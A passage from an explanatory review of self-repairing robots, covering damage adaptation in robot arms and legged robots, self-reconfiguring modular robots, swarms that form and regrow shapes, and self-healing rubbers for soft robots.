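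Explicit estimates show their clearest advantage in simulated robot arms. In *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a controller plans movements from camera images, and a separate program corrects the commands that carry them out. After each short burst of movement, the program calculates what command would have made the original robot move as the arm just did. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the calculated command is half the one sent.

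The program then compares three explanations for each direction of movement: nothing has changed, every command is scaled or shifted by a fixed amount, or the change depends on what the arm is doing, as when it picks up something heavy. It gives an explanation more weight only when that explanation correctly predicts the next results. If the evidence suggests that the arm's response has halved, the program roughly doubles its commands.

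With one of the controllers tested, RoboAda succeeded in 69.6% of tasks across all the hidden changes, compared with 44.8% for a method based on latent estimates and 33.0% without adaptation. The latent method also made unchanged robots perform noticeably worse. RoboAda largely avoided this because its possible explanations always included "nothing has changed".

RoboAda's designers assume that the plan is usually still right and only the commands are wrong. This assumption is reasonable for a weak motor or a hidden load, which a few numbers can describe. It fails for a robot that has lost its lower legs, which needs a different way of walking because no correction to the old commands can move a missing joint. None of these comparisons between explicit and other estimates involved a missing limb.

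Kim's results come closer to testing this, since some of those simulated robots lost all or part of a leg. Kim's program had information about the type of damage and the affected leg, and it chose better final gaits than a program modelled on intelligent trial and error, which lacked that information. But the two programs also predicted and selected gaits differently, so the damage information may not explain the gap.

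### The leg stays broken

All these methods restore a robot's ability to do a particular task. The six-legged robots could again walk forward or reach a target, the four-legged ones could follow a commanded speed, and the arms could put a gripper in the right place. None of the robots regained the lost part or the force it had supplied. Many remained slower or less reliable than before, and a robot that has lost a leg has fewer gaits available if it loses another.

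Compensation may put more strain on the remaining body. In *Nine Trials to Recover*, Zhang measured how far the blocks stretched and found that 50 of the 69 robots that recovered deformed more with their new gait than they had with the old gait after the damage. The average increase was only about 1%, and Zhang did not test whether it would cause further damage. Rejecting every gait that increased the deformation would have lost about half of the improvement.

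In Cully and colleagues' experiments, one robot had a makeshift repair to the tip of one leg. After the search, it reached 0.30 metres per second, close to the intact robot's 0.32. The injury may have been milder than a missing leg, and the researchers had to make the repair themselves.

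## How do modular robots replace or rejoin their parts?

A robot that replaces its own broken modules needs modules that can move, connectors that open and close without a technician, and a plan for rearranging the modules. Engineers call robots with these abilities self-reconfiguring. *MODUR* (Gu, Lam and colleagues, 2025) defines them as robots that form larger systems by changing how their modules connect.

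### Identical modules

The idea dates from the 1980s. In *A Dynamically Reconfigurable Robotic System*, Fukuda and Nakagawa (1987) proposed a robot made of "cells" that could detach and recombine by themselves to suit a task. In *Self organizing robots based on cell structures*, Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (1988) added that such a robot, which they named CEBOT, could automatically repair or replace a damaged cell. Their experiments tested only the movements this would require, with cells approaching one another, connecting and separating.

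CEBOT's cells came in different types, so a spare had to be the same type as the cell it replaced. In the 1990s, engineers at the Japanese research institute AIST made all their modules identical, so any spare could fill any gap. Murata, Kurokawa and Kokaji noted in *Self-Configurable Machine* that outside agents usually design, produce and maintain a machine, whereas many natural systems evolve, multiply and repair themselves. The AIST modules did some of their own maintenance.

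The module, called a Fractum, moves on a flat surface and has three electromagnets and three pairs of permanent magnets. An electromagnet's polarity determines whether it is pulled into the gap between a neighbour's permanent magnets or pushed out. With the right sequence of pulls and pushes, one module swings 60° around another. Neighbouring modules exchange messages by light.

Yoshida, Murata and colleagues describe a test with eleven modules in *Self-Reconfigurable Modular Robots*. Ten formed a triangle and one was a spare. When the researchers cut the power to one module, the others disconnected it and restored the triangle. According to the team, this was the first hardware experiment to show self-repair with more than ten modules. They don't report how long the repair took or how often it succeeded.

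The modules' first program stored the target form as a list of permitted neighbourhoods. In a triangle of ten, a corner module touches two edge modules. An edge module touches one corner module, two other edge modules and the centre, and the centre touches six edge modules. A module whose neighbours did not match the list moved at random, and it moved more often the worse the mismatch. *Self-Assembly and Self-Repair Method for a Distributed Mechanical System* (Tomita, Murata and colleagues, 1999) reports that, in simulation, this method built the ten-module triangle in 97% of attempts but a 15-module triangle in only 73%. The success rate fell because purely local rules gave the larger group too little direction.

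Tomita's team therefore wrote a second program, which grows the target form in layers. The modules first pick one module at random as the starting point. Every module carries the same blueprint, a table of the connections each position should have at each stage of growth. The starting module recruits neighbours for the first layer, these recruit the next layer, and so on. Modules that have not yet joined circulate anticlockwise around the edge until the structure has a place for them. In simulation, this method built a 25-module pinwheel in all 1,000 attempts and a 75-module wrench in 979 of 1,000. In the failed attempts, the modules had enclosed a hole that they could not easily fill.

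### Replacing a lost module

Growing in layers also makes repair simpler, because the robot can go back to a stage before the damage mattered and grow again from there. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Detect the failure.** Each module in the structure checks the neighbours it has joined. If one does not answer, the module treats it as lost.
2. **Detach the failed module.** If the failed module is still in place, its neighbours have to cut it off, as they did in the test with eleven modules. The simulations skipped this step by removing the lost modules outright.
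3. **Go back a few stages.** The module that noticed the loss sends out a signal with the lost module's layer number, and the others pass it on. Modules that joined in later layers become spares again. Those from earlier layers return to the connections they had at that stage.
4. **Bring in spares and reconnect.** The spares circulate around the edge, and the structure grows through the remaining stages until it matches the target form.

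Only the last step needs a description of the whole body. A module needs to store only its neighbours and their layer numbers to detect a loss, and a record of its own earlier connections to go back. The spares follow the edge without a map, but they need the blueprint to determine where to stop and which connections to make.

In one simulation, the 75-module wrench, which had ten spares, lost three modules, then six more while the signal about the first loss was still spreading. It went back to stage 19 and regrew completely. Tomita's team gives success rates only for building a shape, not for repairing one. If the starting module is lost, the others have to choose a new one and begin again.

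The nine losses used up all but one of the spares. Tomita and colleagues say the critical difference between mechanical modules and living cells is that modules cannot divide. An animal can grow new cells to close a wound, but this robot can repair itself only until it runs out of spares.

### Rejoining after a kick

A robot can also fall apart without any of its modules breaking. *Towards Robotic Self-reassembly After Explosion* (Yim, Shirmohammadi and colleagues, 2007) describes a two-legged robot built from 15 modules in three clusters, each with four jointed modules and a camera. Screws held each cluster together, but only magnets joined the clusters. When the researchers kicked the robot in the midsection as it walked, the three clusters separated at the magnets.

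The researchers had designed the robot to break at the joints between its clusters. Weak joints there can absorb the energy of an impact and protect the parts inside, much as a ski binding releases a boot before the leg breaks. The researchers did not consider damage to the modules, so the robot never had to find or replace a broken part.

Each cluster detected the separation when its infrared messages to the others went unanswered. It used an accelerometer to sense which way was down and turned itself upright. Each camera carried a light that blinked in its own pattern, so a cluster could turn on the spot until it saw another and identify it by its light. Two clusters crawled together and joined, then found the third. The complete robot stood up and resumed walking.

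The clusters needed information about the whole robot to decide which of them should join and when the body was complete. The programmers also supplied the walking movements, which they recorded by bending the robot into a series of poses. Yim's team does not report how long the reassembly took or how often it succeeded.

### Expelling the controlling unit

When the three clusters are together, one of them controls the others. This lets the robot move as a single body, but such a robot may stop working altogether if the controlling part fails. Mathews, Christensen and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *Mergeable nervous systems for robots* by allowing any unit to take control.

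The units are small wheeled robots, 17 centimetres across, that grip one another with three metal fingers. Joined units form a tree, and the unit at its root, called the brain unit, makes the decisions for the whole body. When two robots join, one brain unit gives up control to the other.

Each unit stores a description of itself and of every unit further out along its branch, including their sensors, motors, angles of connection and known faults. When a robot joins another, it passes its description up to the new brain unit. Unlike the four-legged robot at Cornell, the merged robot therefore does not have to discover its shape by moving. The units can report their types and positions because the designers gave them a template for each type.

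To detect failures, the brain unit sends a regular signal, or heartbeat, and each unit acknowledges it and passes it on. A unit that stops receiving heartbeats treats the unit above it as faulty, and one that gets no acknowledgement treats the unit below it as faulty.

Mathews and his colleagues had eight units form a Y and then simulated a fault in the brain unit. The three units attached to it detected the fault and let go, and each became the brain unit of a separate robot. The three robots then merged into one, with a shape as close as possible to the original. Next the researchers simulated a fault in an ordinary unit. The robot dropped the part of its body that contained the faulty unit and added two new units to restore the Y.

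After the brain unit failed, no remaining unit had a description of more than one branch of the body. These descriptions were enough to control the three separate robots. Because the robots' own data described only their current bodies, they also needed rules written by the researchers to form a Y again.

Mathews and colleagues calculate how fast such a robot can react, but give no success rate or repair time. A message takes 100 milliseconds to pass between neighbours and has to travel to the brain unit and back, so the slowest reaction takes 0.4 seconds in their four-unit robot and one second in their ten-unit robot. By the same formula, a chain of 100 units would need 20 seconds.

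### Why most modular robots have few modules

A connector has to hold firmly while the robot works, release when the robot rearranges itself, and join again even if the two halves do not line up exactly. The magnets on Yim's robot could pull two clusters together from about a centimetre away, but each magnetic face could hold the weight of only about seven modules, so one cluster of five could hang from it but a chain of two clusters would probably fall. Screws hold better, but the robot cannot undo them.

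The problem is harder in three dimensions, because a module must be able to lift a neighbour, whereas a Fractum only has to overcome friction with the floor. In *A 3-D Self-Reconfigurable Structure*, Murata, Kurokawa and colleagues describe a module that could lift another, which the AIST engineers built in the late 1990s. It weighed about seven kilograms and had six arms, each of which could rotate and grip. One motor drove all twelve movements through clutches and switches. The module was slow, taking about 15 seconds to make a quarter turn. Its arms sagged by up to a centimetre, but the grippers could still correct this. The team tested two modules that were complete except for their onboard processors.

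Identical modules suit mass production, but each one needs its own connectors, electronics and usually motors, even if it makes little use of them in its position in the body. Yim and colleagues had built about 60 modules and thought it inefficient to put a camera on every one. They suggested that clusters with cameras could collect simpler modules that might be unable to move.

Planning becomes harder as modules are added because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. In Reuters' *AI-designed 'metamachines' keep moving after damage*, the roboticist Sam Kriegman says two of his group's leg-like modules can form almost 500 designs, and up to five can form hundreds of billions. A robot cannot compare every route between that many arrangements. The planner for a later AIST robot instead chose an overall direction for a group of modules and looked up the individual moves in a database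 of local rules.

A robot with more modules also has more parts that can fail. If each module has a 99% chance of surviving a mission, a robot that needs all ten of its modules has a 90% chance of surviving, but one that needs all 100 has only a 37% chance. Spares help only if the robot can replace a failed module faster than others fail.

### Recent systems

*Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a recent robot built there from flat, folding modules that share power, sensing and communication. The robot crossed difficult terrain even when one module had lost all three. Tech Briefs reports that sharing only one or two was not enough. The robot compensates for the failed module but does not replace it, and sharing power would not mend a broken motor.

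Kriegman's legged robots can keep moving after someone cuts them apart because each half-metre module has its own motor, battery and computer. Northwestern University's *Evolved robots are born to run and refuse to die* (2026) reports that every separated module can act as an individual robot. The pieces do not rejoin by themselves, and *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (2025) describes people bolting the modules together by hand.

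*TransforMARS* (2025) presents a way to plan how a flying robot made of joined aircraft could move several faulty units to new positions. It notes that nobody had yet reported a successful real-world experiment in which such a robot rearranged itself.

Sikka, Shen and Mou (2026), in *Stress-Sharing for Decentralized Fault Repair in Modular Spacecraft*, address both planning and the need for a blueprint. In their simulations, a module that loses contact with a neighbour sends a distress message giving the direction of the failure. Other modules correct the direction for their own positions and pass the message on. A module then moves towards the nearest failure if its neighbours could still reach one another in at most two steps without it.

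This rule is safe but strict. In a ring of six modules, any one could leave without disconnecting the others, but its two neighbours would then be four steps apart, so the rule forbids the move. A less strict rule would allow more moves, but each module would need more information about the structure around it.

Once the modules have gathered, each tries to retrace its own moves as far as it can without disconnecting the structure. The information needed to restore the old shape is spread across the modules' records of their moves, and no single module stores the whole shape.

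The results depend heavily on the measure of success. For tree-shaped structures, they were:

| Modules at the start | Runs that joined all survivors, 10% failed | Runs that joined all survivors, 30% failed | Average share of survivors joined, 30% failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 87% | 45% | 85% |
| 80 | 56% | 6% | 91% |
| 160 | 37% | 1% | 93% |

If 30% of 160 modules fail, 112 remain, and on average about 104 of them end up in one body. Leaving eight behind may be acceptable for a large antenna, but not if one of the eight carries the only radio. The method uses no spares, so even if every working module rejoins, the spacecraft has fewer of them than before the failures.

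## How do robot swarms form a shape and regrow it?

A robot swarm is a large group of simple robots that coordinate by exchanging messages with their neighbours. The robots often have no connectors, so they can drift out of place. Each one has to be cheap because a swarm may have hundreds of them.

Living tissues form shapes under similar limits, and *Morphogenesis in Robot Swarms* (Slavkov, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways they do it. Cells in a fruit-fly embryo first get information about their position and then develop accordingly. The digits of a mouse's paw form through a local process that repeats at regular distances and doesn't require cells to have that information. Engineers have tried both approaches with the Kilobot, a robot about three centimetres wide that shuffles along on vibrating legs and sends infrared messages up to ten centimetres. A Kilobot that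 receives a message can estimate the sender's distance but not its direction.

### A picture in every robot

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal at Harvard University had 1,024 Kilobots assemble into shapes such as a starfish. Every robot carried the same program and picture of the target shape. The robots began in a tightly packed group, with no information about their own positions. An experimenter then placed four seed robots beside the group to mark where the shape should start and which way it should face.

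The seeds send out a number, and each robot adds one before passing it on, so a robot's number gives its distance from the seeds in steps. Each robot compares its number with its neighbours' numbers to determine whether it is on the outer edge of the group, where nothing blocks its way. Robots on the edge set off at random moments, which prevents crowding. Each one follows the edge to the seeds by keeping a steady distance from the robots it passes.

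There, the robot works out its coordinates from robots that already have theirs. Suppose one stationary robot is at (0, 0) and another at (8, 0), in centimetres, and a newcomer measures distances of 10 and 6 to them. The newcomer could be at (8, 6) or at the mirror-image point (8, −6). It can tell which by measuring its distance to a third robot at (0, 6), which is 8 centimetres from the first point and more than 14 from the second. The three reference robots must not be in a line, or both points would still fit the measurements. Once the newcomer has stopped, other robots can use it as a reference, so the coordinate system spreads with the shape.

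The robot compares its coordinates with the picture. If it is outside the shape, it keeps following the edge. Once inside, it stops when it is about to leave the shape or when it meets a stationary robot with the same step number. The shape therefore fills in layers.

The full swarm formed two shapes in about 12 hours each. Rubenstein's team also ran 11 experiments with smaller groups, and every group completed its shape without anyone recharging or reprogramming a robot. To measure accuracy, the team compared each robot's calculated position with its true position as seen by a camera. The positions matched well but not perfectly, because small errors added up and bent the whole shape or left gaps in it. When about 100 robots formed the same rectangle ten times, they packed together differently inside it each time.

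The team had proved that the method always completes the shape if the robots behave ideally, but a thousand cheap robots running for hours don't behave ideally. A robot with a stalled motor blocks the ones behind it. A robot pushed aside by another keeps broadcasting its old coordinates, so newcomers that rely on it miscalculate their own positions. Neither robot has a sensor that would reveal the fault, but each fault changes the distances between neighbours in a characteristic way. Once these changes reveal the fault, the stalled robot can restart its motors or signal the others to go around it, and the displaced robot can recalculate its position.

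These measures correct faults during assembly. The team left recovery from large-scale damage to future work. In principle, spare robots could rebuild a missing arm of the starfish, because any robot with correct coordinates can check whether it is inside the picture. Enough of the old structure would have to remain for them to calculate those coordinates.

### Arms without a picture

Slavkov and colleagues gave about 300 Kilobots neither a picture nor coordinates. Each robot stored two numbers, *u* and *v*, which stand for the concentrations of two imaginary chemicals. The robots updated these numbers with reaction-diffusion equations, which Alan Turing proposed in 1952 as a way for chemicals to form patterns in a growing organism:

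∂*u*/∂*t* = *R*[(*Au* + *Bv* + *C*) − *γᵤu*] + *Dᵤ*∇²*u*

∂*v*/∂*t* = *R*[(*Eu* − *F*) − *γᵥv*] + *Dᵥ*∇²*v*

In each line, the bracketed part is the rate at which the robot produces the chemical, and the next term is the rate at which the chemical decays. The last term is diffusion, which a robot calculates by subtracting its own concentration from each neighbour's and adding up the differences, so the chemical in effect flows from robots with more of it to robots with less. The team set *A* = 0.08, *B* = −0.08, *C* = 0.03, *E* = 0.1, *F* = 0.12, *γᵤ* = 0.03 and *γᵥ* = 0.06, with *R* = 160, *Dᵤ* = 0.5 and *Dᵥ* = 10. The program kept each production rate between zero and a maximum.

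With these values, production and decay balance at *u* = 2.28 and *v* = 1.8, and a swarm in which every robot held those values would never change. If *u* rises to 2.38 in one robot, the square bracket in the first equation goes from 0 to 0.005, so *u* rises further. The bracket in the second goes to 0.01, so *v* also rises, and because *B* is negative, a higher *v* lowers *u*. If both chemicals stayed where they were, *v* would soon bring *u* back into balance. But *v* diffuses 20 times as readily as *u*, so much of it spreads to the surrounding robots and suppresses *u* there. This leaves a spot of high *u* surrounded by a zone where no other spot can form.

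A spot becomes an arm because robots leave the edge between spots and gather at the spots. They first wait about ten minutes for the pattern to settle. A robot then starts moving if it is on the edge of the swarm, has little *u*, and has no moving neighbours. It detects that it is on the edge when it has fewer neighbours than its neighbours have on average. It follows the edge and stops when it comes close to a robot with a lot of *u*. As robots arrive, the chemicals spread into them and the spot shifts outward, so it stays at the tip of the growing arm. If the spot stayed with its original robots, newcomers would surround it and later arrivals would pass without stopping.

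In all nine runs that started from a disc, the swarm grew arms over about three hours. Five of the runs produced a regular cross with four arms, which later gave way to less regular shapes. A swarm of 110 robots grew three arms, because the equations fix the distance between spots and a smaller disc has room for fewer spots. In three control runs, the team gave the robots random concentrations and switched the chemistry off, and no arms grew.

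Slavkov and colleagues then damaged the swarm. When they removed an arm but left part of its spot, the arm grew back with a small dent in the middle. When they removed two arms and their entire spots, neither grew back, and the other two arms grew longer. When they cut a swarm in half and left the halves close together, the halves merged into one.

After each injury, this swarm regrew the same kind of shape, a body with evenly spaced arms, which its equations and movement rules favour. A particular arm came back only if enough of its chemical pattern survived. The damage tests were single demonstrations, so there is little evidence of how reliable the regrowth is. A body whose arms can grow back in different places may be good enough for covering an area, but not for forming a wrench, which needs a more exact shape.

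### A local rule for a chosen image

Slavkov's team ran 122 simulations to find suitable values for its equations. Adjusting a few numbers works for spots and stripes, but no one could find a rule for a picture of a lizard that way. In *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*, Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) found the rule by training a neural network. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update by the same rule, each using only its own state and those of the adjacent cells, and in a neural cellular automaton that rule is a small neural network.

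Each cell stores 16 numbers. Three give its colour and a fourth its opacity, which also marks whether the cell counts as alive. The other 12 have no set meaning, and the cells can use them as signals, much as the Kilobots used *u* and *v*. For each of the 16 numbers, the program also calculates how steeply it changes from left to right and from top to bottom across the neighbouring cells. This gives a list **p** of 48 numbers, and the cell's new state is

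**s**′ = **s** + *m*[**W**₂ max(0, **W**₁**p** + **b**₁) + **b**₂]

Here **s** is the old state, and **W**₁, **W**₂, **b**₁ and **b**₂ contain the network's roughly 8,000 adjustable weights, which are the same in every cell. The factor *m* is randomly 0 or 1, so on average half the cells skip each update. This lets the rule work without a common clock. The program resets a cell to zero unless that cell or an adjacent one has an opacity above 0.1, so the pattern can grow only outward from living cells.

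Training starts from a single living cell. The program applies the rule between 64 and 96 times and then compares the grid with the target image:

*L* = Σᵢ Σ꜀ (*s*ᵢ꜀ − *t*ᵢ꜀)²

The sum covers the four visible numbers *c* of every cell *i*, and *t* is the value in the target image. The program traces the error back through all the updates and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

A rule trained this way grew the image, but the training didn't cover what happened afterwards, so some patterns died out and others kept growing. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 1,024 grids and used the results of earlier rounds as new starting points, which trained the rule to keep a finished image stable and correct a flawed one. In dynamical systems terms, the image became an attractor, a state to which the grid returns from many nearby states. Some of these rules could already regrow missing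 parts. To make this reliable, the team erased random circles from some of the grids before each round of training. The resulting rules also repaired rectangular holes, which were not used in training.

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) reports that activity in such a grid rises over a broad area around a wound. It also measures how much one cell's past helps predict another cell's next state. After damage, this influence pointed inward near the wound and outward farther away.

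The regrown image matches the original apart from small errors, although no cell contains a copy of it. The target image is part of the loss, which the program uses only during training. Afterwards, only the weights retain information about the target. The rule has more weights than the 6,400 numbers needed to store the image itself (40 by 40 cells with four numbers each). In a sense, every cell still carries the whole target in these weights, though no one can read it from them. Whether a target set by engineers counts as the swarm's own is a separate question.

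*StampCA conditional neural cellular automata* describes a version that stores the target design in the starting cell's state. A single rule can then grow many designs, even side by side in the same grid.

### Cells made of hardware

Mordvintsev and colleagues estimated that a physical cell would need only about 10 kilobytes of memory for the rule and 256 bytes for its state. Engineers have since built such cells, but these have mostly recognised shapes rather than grown them. A flat system from 2022 needed a power cable, and all its cells had to face the same way because they needed a shared left and right. Woiwode, Marten and Rosenhahn (2025) removed both limits in *A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata*. Their five-centimetre squares run on batteries, join in any of four orientations, and keep their state when pulled apart. The team trained the rule on cells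 with varying orientations.

*Smart Cellular Bricks for Decentralized Shape Classification and Damage Recovery* (Moreno, Faina and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest test so far, with shapes built from up to 197 plug-together cubes. Each brick exchanges messages with the bricks on its six faces and uses them to identify the kind of object it belongs to. In all three three-minute runs for each object, every brick in a plane, a guitar, a boat and a table identified the object correctly. The researchers then silenced up to 15% of the bricks at random. The plane and the boat tolerated this well, but one silent brick in the neck of the guitar could cut off communication between its two ends.

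The bricks could recognise a kind of shape as well as particular examples. They correctly classified a table with five short legs in odd places, but mistook a small table for a chair. This flexibility is a problem for repair because a damaged table may look like an intact chair. Moreno and colleagues therefore trained another version of the rule, which receives a compressed description of one shape. Each cell predicts whether a neighbour is missing and on which side. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time on digitally damaged shapes.

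The team also used these predictions to guide growth. Starting from a few cells, the program added a cell wherever the existing ones signalled a gap, until they signalled none. The match with the original shape depended on how many numbers each cell could store:

| Object | Match with 20 numbers | Match with 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Car | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Chair | 0.53 | 0.93 |
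| Table | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Aircraft | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Guitar | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| House | 0.21 | 0.64 |

The method aims to restore the original shape, and with enough memory it comes close for most objects. The physical bricks can identify the shape they form, but they cannot move and a person has to plug in each one, so regrowth still happens only on a computer. Moreno and colleagues say that active self-repair will require bricks that can move or recruit others from a supply.

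### Collectives that flow and stiffen

Some recent robot collectives work similarly to putty, which mends without any plan of its shape because it flows when pressed and then holds together. In *Material-like robotic collectives with spatiotemporal control of strength and shape*, Devlin, Kim and colleagues describe a group of disc-shaped robots that can change from solid to fluid and back. UC Santa Barbara's *How to Get a Robot Collective to Act Like a Smart Material* (2025) explains that the idea came from embryos, in which jostling cells soften a tissue while it takes shape.

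The collective has 20 robots, each seven centimetres across. Magnets around each robot's rim hold it to its neighbours, and eight motorised gears push against them. If the gears push with a constant force, the robots tend to stay locked in place. If the force fluctuates, they slip past one another and the group flows. When the fluctuations stop, the group stiffens again. Fluctuating forces also use less power on average than constant pushing, though Devlin says in Kristof's *Robots as Materials?* that changing shape may take longer.

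Part of the group can flow while the rest stays rigid, so the collective can fill a gap in a structure while the rigid part bears a load. Devlin and colleagues demonstrated such healing, and the collective supported 700 newtons, roughly the weight of a 70-kilogram person. The researchers shine polarised light on the group, and a sensor on top of each robot detects the polarisation. All the robots can then work out at once which way to push, without a picture or messages from their neighbours. Because people control the direction of growth from outside and nothing in the material favours one shape over another, whether a mended structure regains its old shape depends on how they steer it.

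Ma, Chong and colleagues (2026) used no such signal in *Cross-link collective*. Their modules are thin, 25-gram robots that bend from a straight line into a U and back. Velcro strips on their arms catch on one another. A single module barely moves on a level floor, but modules that hook together form chains that travel faster. When ten modules moved down a gentle slope through a field of posts, the longer chains tended to break, which kept the group from jamming. More of the modules were unattached after the posts than before them.

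The team added a rule to help the group rejoin. A module that senses no tugs from others bends faster and sounds a buzzer. Modules that detect the buzzer stop and pass the signal on, which gives the separated module time to catch up. With this rule, an average of 1.4 of the ten modules got stuck on a slope without posts, compared with 3.4 without the rule.

This collective recovers its cohesion rather than a particular shape or kind of shape, since its chains form and break as the modules happen to meet. It therefore tolerates failures, because no position in the group needs filling. Across the experiments on slopes, 29 of 650 modules stopped bending, mostly because of flat batteries, and the others dragged them along in their chains or left them behind.

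## How do soft robots heal cuts in their bodies, wiring and skins?

A chain of Velcro-covered robots mends when its loose modules hook together again. Self-healing rubber mends in a similar way, but the parts that separate and rejoin are groups of atoms.

Engineers want self-healing rubber because soft robots are easy to cut. Many soft robots move by inflation. In a rubber finger, for example, air or water fills a chamber and makes the finger bend. Terryn, Roels and colleagues (2020), in *Room Temperature Self-Healing in Soft Pneumatic Robotics*, point out that a gripper that sorts fruit and vegetables may meet thorns, twigs and broken glass. A punctured finger leaks but may keep working weakly until the hole tears further. A new finger costs little, but a person usually has to fit it. The old one is hard to recycle because permanent links hold its silicone molecules together.

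### Stored glue or reversible bonds

One way to make a material heal is to store a healing agent inside it, usually in microscopic capsules. A crack breaks the capsules, and the liquid that runs out hardens in the gap. Each capsule works only once, so the same spot can heal only a limited number of times. The damage also usually has to be small. Capsules suit hard plastics better than rubber because they break open only if their shells are brittle and the surrounding material is stiffer than the shells.

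Tadakuma, an engineer at Tohoku University in Japan, uses vessels instead of capsules. In this design, called Robotic Blood Vessels, tubes of liquid run around a soft robot's body. Liquid oozes from a wound and hardens to become part of the body. This adds new material, but only until the liquid runs out.

The other approach relies on the material's own bonds instead of a stored healing agent. Rubber consists of long molecules tied together at intervals by crosslinks. If the crosslinks can open and close, the rubber can heal repeatedly in the same place.

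### How a Diels-Alder rubber heals

Terryn's group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel makes rubber with crosslinks of this kind. Each crosslink forms when two small ring-shaped groups of atoms, a furan and a maleimide, join in what chemists call a Diels-Alder reaction:

furan + maleimide ⇌ crosslink

The double arrow means that the reaction runs both ways. Some crosslinks are always opening while others close, and at a steady temperature the two rates come to balance. The balance point depends on a number *K*:

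*K* = [crosslinks] / ([free furans] × [free maleimides])

The square brackets stand for concentrations. Forming a crosslink releases heat, so warming the rubber favours breaking crosslinks and lowers *K*. For example, consider a rubber in which furan and maleimide each have a total concentration of 1. If *K* is 90 at room temperature, 90% of the groups are linked, because 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 90. If heating lowers *K* to 7.8, only 70% are linked, because 0.7 / (0.3 × 0.3) is about 7.8. When the rubber cools, *K* rises and the broken crosslinks form again.

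A knife breaks these crosslinks first because they are the weakest bonds in the network. This leaves free furans and maleimides on both faces of the cut. The faces never match perfectly when someone puts them back together, so microscopic gaps remain between them. Heating opens more crosslinks, which lets the long molecules move more freely. New crosslinks at the edge of each gap pull its sides together, closing it from the edge inwards like a zip. Cooling then restores the full number of crosslinks, including those that span the cut.

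The faces have to touch because a furan can link only to a maleimide it comes into contact with. They should also touch soon after the cut, because the free groups on an exposed face gradually link to others on the same face. Terryn and colleagues simulated this at room temperature and found that 84% of the maleimides freed by a cut were still available after an hour, 23% after 12 hours and 10% after a day. They expect a delay to slow healing greatly, although the rubber might eventually become just as strong. Heating makes the delay less important because it reopens some of the crosslinks.

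In 2017 the Brussels group used such rubbers to build a soft gripper, a soft hand and a set of artificial muscles. The researchers cut or pierced all three, then heated them to about 80 °C. Each recovered nearly all its performance, with no weak spot at the scar. A gripper had to go into a healing station, such as an oven. Terryn and colleagues note that engineers can instead build a heater into the robot, but this makes the robot larger and more complicated.

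### Measuring how well a cut has healed

Researchers usually report a material's healing efficiency, which compares a healed sample with an undamaged one:

healing efficiency = 100% × (value after healing) / (value before damage)

Researchers can calculate healing efficiency from the stress at which a sample breaks or from how far it stretches before breaking. Undamaged strips of the Brussels group's room-temperature rubber broke at 0.1 megapascals (MPa), after stretching by 245%. If a healed strip broke at 0.08 MPa, after stretching by 220%, its healing efficiency would be 80% by stress and about 90% by stretch. A percentage therefore means little unless the researchers also report what they measured.

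A material with a high healing efficiency can also be weak. A strip of this rubber 5.5 millimetres wide and 2 millimetres thick breaks under a force of about 1.1 newtons, the weight of 110 grams, and even a perfectly healed strip would hold no more than that.

### Healing without an oven

To heal at room temperature, a rubber needs long molecules that can move and plenty of free groups on the cut faces. These requirements conflict because a network with more crosslinks leaves more free groups when cut, but its molecules have less room to move. An earlier Brussels rubber had many crosslinks and was fairly tough, but it regained at most 40% of its breaking stress at 30 °C.

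For the new rubber, Terryn and colleagues used half as many maleimides as furans. Fewer crosslinks could form, so the molecules moved more easily, and the surplus furans gave the maleimides more possible partners at a cut. But the new rubber was also nearly 70 times softer than one with equal numbers of the two groups, with a stiffness of 0.12 MPa compared with 8.2 MPa.

The researchers cut a strip in two, pressed the halves together for three seconds, and could then stretch the strip by a few percent. Few crosslinks had formed by then, and the halves held mainly because their surfaces were sticky. The researchers then cut 24 more strips with a scalpel, fitted the halves together by hand, and tested them after one, three, seven or 14 days. Healing efficiency took one to two weeks to reach 80–97%. They also made a soft hand from this rubber, which recovered without heating from several injuries,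 including a cut right through it.

Other materials heal at room temperature with different bonds. Terryn and colleagues compare several that might suit soft robots:

| Bonds that re-form | Stiffness (MPa) | Highest breaking stress (MPa) | Healing efficiency at 25 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bonds (ESPCI, Paris) | 0.25 | 3.0 | 90% after 3 hours |
| Hydrogen bonds (UC) | 17 | 1.94 | 90% after 24 hours |
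| Hydrogen bonds (SupraPolix) | 0.8 | 0.35 | 90% after 24 hours |
| Bonds between metals and organic groups | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90% after 48 hours |
| Bonds that exchange partners | 0.05 | 0.5 | 97% after 24 hours |
| Diels-Alder bonds (Brussels) | 0.12 | 0.1 | 80–97% after 7–14 days |

The Diels-Alder rubber is both the weakest and the slowest to heal. A strip of the Paris material with the same dimensions could hold about three kilograms after healing for three hours, so a material can heal at room temperature without being as weak as the Brussels one. Strength and healing conflict most clearly within one kind of chemistry, where an engineer can gain mobility only by giving up crosslinks.

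Some hydrogen-bonded materials heal quickly because of how their crosslinks are built. In the SupraPolix material, each crosslink is a cluster of several hydrogen bonds. A cluster can begin to hold when only a few of its bonds have formed, so the material regains some strength immediately and more as the remaining bonds form.

Terryn and colleagues call a material autonomous if it heals without any stimulus except the force that damaged it. The new rubber meets that definition, but the researchers still had to line up the halves of each strip by hand. Some soft robots can line up their own cut surfaces. One design combines self-healing material with thin artificial muscles that contract in a planned order. These muscles can close deep lengthwise cuts and gaps where some material is missing.

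### Wiring that finds a way round a hole

Healing the rubber around a cut wire does not reconnect the wire. Markvicka, Bartlett and Majidi (2018) instead made a soft sheet in which current takes a new path around a cut, although the rubber itself does not heal.

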